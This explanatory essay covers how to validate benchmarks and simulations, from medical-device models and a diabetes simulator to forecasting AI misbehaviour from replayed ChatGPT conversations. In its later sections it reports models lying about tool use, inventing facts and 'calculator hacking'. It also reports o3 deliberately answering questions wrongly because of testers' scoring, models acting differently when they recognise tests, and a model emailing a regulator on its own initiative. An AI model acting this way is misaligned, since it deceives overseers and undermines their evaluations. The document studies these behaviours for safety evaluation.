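Benchmarks have sometimes predicted results in use. The clearest case is the written biology tests, where models that did well alone also raised novices' scores. The novices faced the same questions as the models, so there was little room for the result to change. Coding benchmarks also seem to have predicted the direction of progress, though they did not predict the size of the benefit. METR's maintainers generally accepted more patches from models with higher test scores, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each new generation of tools.

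A trial can show how to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of practical results. Based on METR's averages, multiplying a model's SWE-bench Verified score by about 0.55 gives an estimate of how often its patches would be accepted relative to human patches, so a score of 80% would become 44%. But the conversion may not hold for other models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5's code to be of substantially lower quality. To trust such a conversion, researchers would need results for many models on both measures, just as statisticians need many trials to validate a surrogate endpoint.

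Trials can also correct expert judgement, which people often use when they have only a benchmark score. Before the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was. But the trial doesn't show whether they were right about how much AI would help, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 (27/12) lies inside its confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

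METR is considering several study designs that could keep up better with new models. One gives every developer the same fixed tasks, so nobody can withhold the ones best suited to AI, but these tasks may be less realistic. Another is a shorter experiment with higher pay. A third assigns each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This also prevents developers from withholding particular tasks, but it may drive away more of the people who depend on AI, and it needs more participants to detect the same effect.

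## Simulated patients and simulated deployment

Trials with real users are slow, and some failures are too dangerous to risk with real people. Researchers can instead simulate the users or the setting in which they use a product, but must then show that the simulated results would also occur in reality.

### Verification, validation and applicability

Engineers who use computer models to design medical devices ask three separate questions: whether the software solves the equations correctly, whether the results match reality, and whether that match is relevant to the decision they have to make. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) built its 2018 standard, V&V 40, around these questions, and the FDA's 2023 guidance for device makers follows the standard. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains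 the FDA's approach.

- **Verification** checks that the program implements the mathematical model correctly and that its numerical errors are small. It needs no data from patients.
- **Validation** compares the model's results with observations of the real world.
- **Applicability** is the relevance of the model and its validation evidence to the context of use.

Suppose a company simulates a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, to find out whether it will crack after years of heartbeats. If the answer stays the same when the engineers use a finer grid, they have some evidence that the program solves its equations accurately. If the predicted strains match those in stents squeezed on a laboratory bench, they have validated the model for squeezing. But an artery in the leg also bends and twists, which the bench test did not cover. Pathmanathan lists similar mismatches in biomedical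 models, such as using animal data for a question about people, data from healthy people for a question about patients, or data from adults for a question about children.

The amount of evidence a company needs to trust a model depends on the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, this risk combines the model's influence on the decision, relative to other evidence, with the consequences of a mistake. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies this rule to a model of the plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. In one case, the manufacturer relies on the simulation alone to approve a changed design. In the other, the simulation supplements physical tests of the plates. The model has more influence in the first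 case, so the manufacturer needs better grounds for trusting it.

Under the FDA's approach, a company states the question and the context of use, assesses the risk, and only then sets a target for each kind of evidence. For a bench test, the target might be one sample, several, or enough for a statistical comparison. The guidance doesn't specify which target a given risk requires, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about it.

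The guidance also leaves out stand-alone machine-learning models, because it concerns models built from physical or biological principles. FDA's draft on AI in drug decisions, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, has a similar seven-step process. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the draft also assesses risk by combining the model's influence with the consequences of an error.

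### A diabetes simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They have to inject it or use a pump, and too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose. In an artificial pancreas, an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to choose the dose that an insulin pump delivers. A faulty algorithm could kill someone, so developers need to test the algorithm before they connect it to a person.

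*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator that the universities of Virginia and Padova developed for this purpose. Its equations track glucose from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and then into the tissues. They also calculate how much glucose the liver releases and how insulin affects both processes. Each virtual patient has 26 adjustable parameters, the most important of which describe how strongly the liver and other tissues respond to insulin. The simulator also models the errors of real glucose sensors and the delay before insulin from a pump reaches the blood.

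The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Many earlier diabetes simulators predicted only a group's average result, but a dose that suits the average patient can be dangerous for others. Kovatchev and colleagues give each virtual patient a carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin can cover without pushing glucose more than slightly below its fasting level. The following doses for a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate come from the virtual adults' ratios.

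| Virtual adult | Grams covered by one unit | Largest suitable dose for the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive to insulin | 21.1 | 2.4 units |
| Average ratio | 10.5 | 4.8 units |
| Least sensitive to insulin | 4.6 | 10.9 units |

An algorithm that gave everyone 4.8 units would give the most sensitive adult twice their suitable dose and the least sensitive adult less than half of theirs. The group's average glucose could still look acceptable.

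In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. In April it allowed a human trial for which simulation was the only evidence of the algorithm's safety and effectiveness. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulation represents the differences between people better than a small animal trial. They also warn that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people, and that its purpose is to test extreme situations and eliminate poor algorithms. According to the review *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since used animal experiments to design such algorithms.

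In *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (2010), Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues tested in real patients an algorithm that they had designed entirely on the 300 virtual patients. Episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 with ordinary pump treatment to 5 with the algorithm, and overnight time in the target range rose from 64% to 78%. This shows that the simulator helped to produce a useful algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the simulated glucose levels were accurate, because the algorithm receives a new sensor reading every few minutes and can correct for a patient who responds differently from the simulation.

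### Where real patients differed

Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that, in later trials, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in patients using an artificial pancreas than in the virtual patients. Errors in this direction matter most for safety, because an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin could have looked safe in the simulator.

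The developers revised the model in 2013. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that they changed how insulin acts when glucose falls below a threshold and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Visentin and colleagues found that the new version matched the glucose levels in a clinical trial. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the developers already knew from trials what the old version had got wrong.

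The data used to build the simulator also limit its applicability. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the developers fitted the original glucose model to data from 204 healthy people, then chose parameters to reproduce the variation among people with diabetes. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) reports that the simulator represented the patients in a clinical trial, but that nobody had yet fitted its model directly to data from people with type 1 diabetes.

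The early versions also represented only a single meal. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, but *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that a virtual patient had the same glucose response to a meal at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added this variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* and extended the simulator's "domain of validity" to a whole day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used another simulator because the UVA/Padova one does not model physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply.

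A related method starts from a patient's own recorded data and calculates what would have happened with different insulin treatment. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) compared the method's predictions with the results of a randomised trial. In one mode of the artificial pancreas, predicted time in the target range was 84.89% and observed time was 84.31%. But time below the range failed the equivalence test, so the study could not show that predicted and observed values differed by less than a chosen margin. Low glucose takes up little of the day, so a simulation can predict time in range closely and still be unreliable about low glucose, which is the main danger.

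All these comparisons are between simulations and patients, so they don't show whether the animal trials that the simulator replaced would have predicted hypoglycaemia any better.

### Simulated customers

AI developers also simulate people. Bean, Payne and colleagues found that simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly in their medical-advice trial. A simulation may do better at comparing versions of one product. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that help customers of the bank Nubank with their payment cards. A language model played the customer, and the simulator generated mock replies from the bank's internal systems.

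One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent. Across the versions, failure scores from the simulated conversations correlated highly with those from the real ones. But four versions are very few and can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would have about a 4% chance of getting the order exactly right.

The bank also used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for its agent. In a live test, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support by 8.82 percentage points. The simulation helped the bank find an improvement, but the bank did not try the rejected models on customers, so the live test can't show whether the simulator rejected better ones. The researchers, some of whom work for the simulator's maker, recommend it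 only for screening out poor candidates before a live test, much as Kovatchev and colleagues do for theirs.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI avoided inventing users by reusing what real ones had already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on the company's GPT-5 series in a study from July 2026. It has five steps:

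1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader, which is itself an AI model, counts how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
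5. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations with the new model.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involve conduct such as inventing facts or lying about using a tool. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

One comparison was with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, so three changes of model give 27 cases in which each method could forecast whether the rate would rise or fall.

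| Size of the actual change | Simulation right about the direction | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the larger changes. Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed were in extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change. Outside extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation did better on these data, but there are few cases, and the same nine categories recur at each change of model.

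The simulation can also estimate the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low.

### A high correlation with little gain

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

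A correlation of 0.91 doesn't contradict this, because some categories are so much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by getting such differences roughly right. Similarly, using today's temperatures in Cairo, London and Helsinki as tomorrow's forecast will give a high correlation across the cities without predicting any change in the weather.

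The published rates for GPT-5.4 provide a check on this. On a logarithmic scale, the actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates. The correlation between the forecast changes and the actual changes is only 0.39, though it rises to 0.73 without the worst forecast. These last two correlations are somewhat inflated, because any error in the previous rate affects both the forecast change and the actual change.

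The rates below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous model |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous model |

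In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast a large fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. This rule gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, so the overall result depends on a few categories. Without the invented-facts category, the simulation would have the better average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the method detects real changes but adds errors of its own where rates change little. A developer can't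 trust it only for large changes, though, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The forecasts were also not fully prospective. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before they looked at the results. The first set did not clearly beat either the previous rates (*p* = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13). In the final analysis, the simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had by then corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this as confirmation. Both corrections made their method look worse. One mistake was copying the previous rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Engineers would call these mistakes failures of verification, because they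 were errors in carrying out a sound method.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the released model works, or because users write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator a second time, on conversations people had already had with GPT-5.4.

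| Comparison | Source of error that it isolates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, with its real behaviour | The simulated environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on old conversations, with GPT-5.4 simulated on its own | The change in conversations |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on old conversations, with its real behaviour | Both together |

The two errors multiply. If the environment makes a behaviour ten times too rare and the old conversations make it twice too rare, the forecast is 20 times too low. If the old conversations make it twice too common, the forecast is only five times too low, so one error can partly offset the other.

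The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In the engineers' terms, the simulation's main problem was validation, because it did not reproduce the model's behaviour even on the right conversations. The change in conversations, a problem of applicability, was a smaller source of error here. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecasts should be much better, but they have not yet shown this for a new release.

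Rates of misbehaviour also varied over a single model's life, typically by more than they differed between successive models. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation. This variation suggests that developers should use their most recent conversations, and that a forecast for one fortnight may not hold for the following month.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To measure it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as real or as tests, and used AI monitors to search the model's reasoning for two signs of awareness.

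| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or score it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| The model reasons that it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The separate copy seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

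These figures weaken the inference from tests to real use only if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose two models misbehave in 1% of the conversations they think are real and never in those they think are tests. If the older model recognises half of the tests and the newer one recognises 99%, the older model misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and the newer one in 0.01%. The newer model looks 50 times safer, although it behaves almost the same with users.

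How often this happens is uncertain. The separate copy was asked directly whether it was looking at a test, and a model that can recognise a test may not do so unprompted. Models also fail many tests that they could recognise. But the monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. In the logs that Kirgis and colleagues read, the o3 model decided to answer some physics questions wrongly because of how it believed testers would treat its score.

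People and animals also react to being studied. Many patients have higher blood pressure in a doctor's office than at home, people often take their pills more regularly when someone is checking, and an experimenter can stress a mouse by handling it. Researchers reduce the problem by measuring unobtrusively, such as with a cuff that records blood pressure through an ordinary day. Reusing real conversations to test an AI system serves the same purpose.

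The parallel is limited in two ways. First, a mouse reacts to the handling, not to the purpose of the experiment, so it cannot adjust its behaviour to give the experimenter the desired result. Second, a patient might try to do this, but a controlled trial compares two groups that are both observed, so any effect observation has on both equally largely cancels out. Safety tests of AI models often estimate how frequently a model misbehaves, with no unobserved group for comparison, so the result includes the whole effect of being observed. Comparing two models removes that effect only if both recognise the test equally often.

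### Making tests more realistic

Developers can't rely on old conversations alone to learn how a model behaves in rare and dangerous situations, so they create these situations with tools such as Petri. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of actions taken by the model being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes two ways to make such audits more convincing.

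In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed another copy an audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
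|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The other technique places the model inside software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in real use. On coding tasks, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for the other four models. Combining the techniques worked better than using either alone, but the rate for the refined audits was still far below 50% for every model. Copies of the model under test also both improved and judged the audits, and a different model might notice clues that they missed.

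Refinement made the audits more realistic, but the auditor drifted away from the situation it was supposed to create, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms rarely addressed the purpose of the test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits, they found more worrying behaviour but in less realistic conversations. Longer audits are therefore better for finding faults in models that seldom adapt to tests, while refinement is better when a tester suspects that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

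Three of the models showed more worrying behaviour in the refined audits, and GPT-5.5 showed less. The content of the audits had also changed, so these results don't show that the three had been hiding something. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often encountered documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore it and had nobody to turn to, and it took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The refined audits did not create that situation. They placed harmful requests inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more often than with the blunt requests it had refused before. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change only the signs that it is a test.

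### Tools and events outside the conversation

An AI agent that edits files or sends messages depends on things that an old conversation doesn't contain. If the new model issues a different command from the old one, nobody knows what the result would have been, and running the command on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues had another model generate the results, using about 120,000 records of their own employees' coding sessions. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, examples of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then compared a real and a simulated ending of the same session. It picked the simulated ending as the real one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

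This is much closer to 50% than Ahlqvist and colleagues got with their audits, but the tasks differ. Williams and colleagues simulated only the end of a real session, while a Petri audit is invented from the start. They had also improved the simulator against the judge over eight rounds. A convincing result can still be wrong. For example, if a command would really have deleted a database but the simulator reports a plausible error, the test misses the damage.

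### Rare failures, new uses and private data

Random samples of conversations often miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If researchers find no failures among *n* conversations, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or three in a million for this sample. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have 300 failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, just as researchers reweight a trial's results for another population.

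The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none, and the researchers conclude that any new kind occurs in no more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. At that rate they would expect 20 cases, and they assume that the audit never misses a kind with ten or more. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit, applied in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

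Reweighting can't help with uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's computer and the old one could not, no old conversation contains a request to do so. People may also ask a more capable model for harder or riskier things. The four releases in the study were similar products, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about larger changes between releases. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file.

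Only a developer has recent conversations with its own models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the forecasts. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore detect large differences between models. Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misconduct such as lying about tools rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference may be due to chance.

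OpenAI also built the grader, a GPT-5 model that labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader failed to detect some kind of lie, that lie would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would still agree. The study therefore measures how well OpenAI can predict its grader's labels, which is useful only to the extent that the labels are correct. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but independent people would have to label a sample of the real conversations to show how much misbehaviour the forecasts miss.
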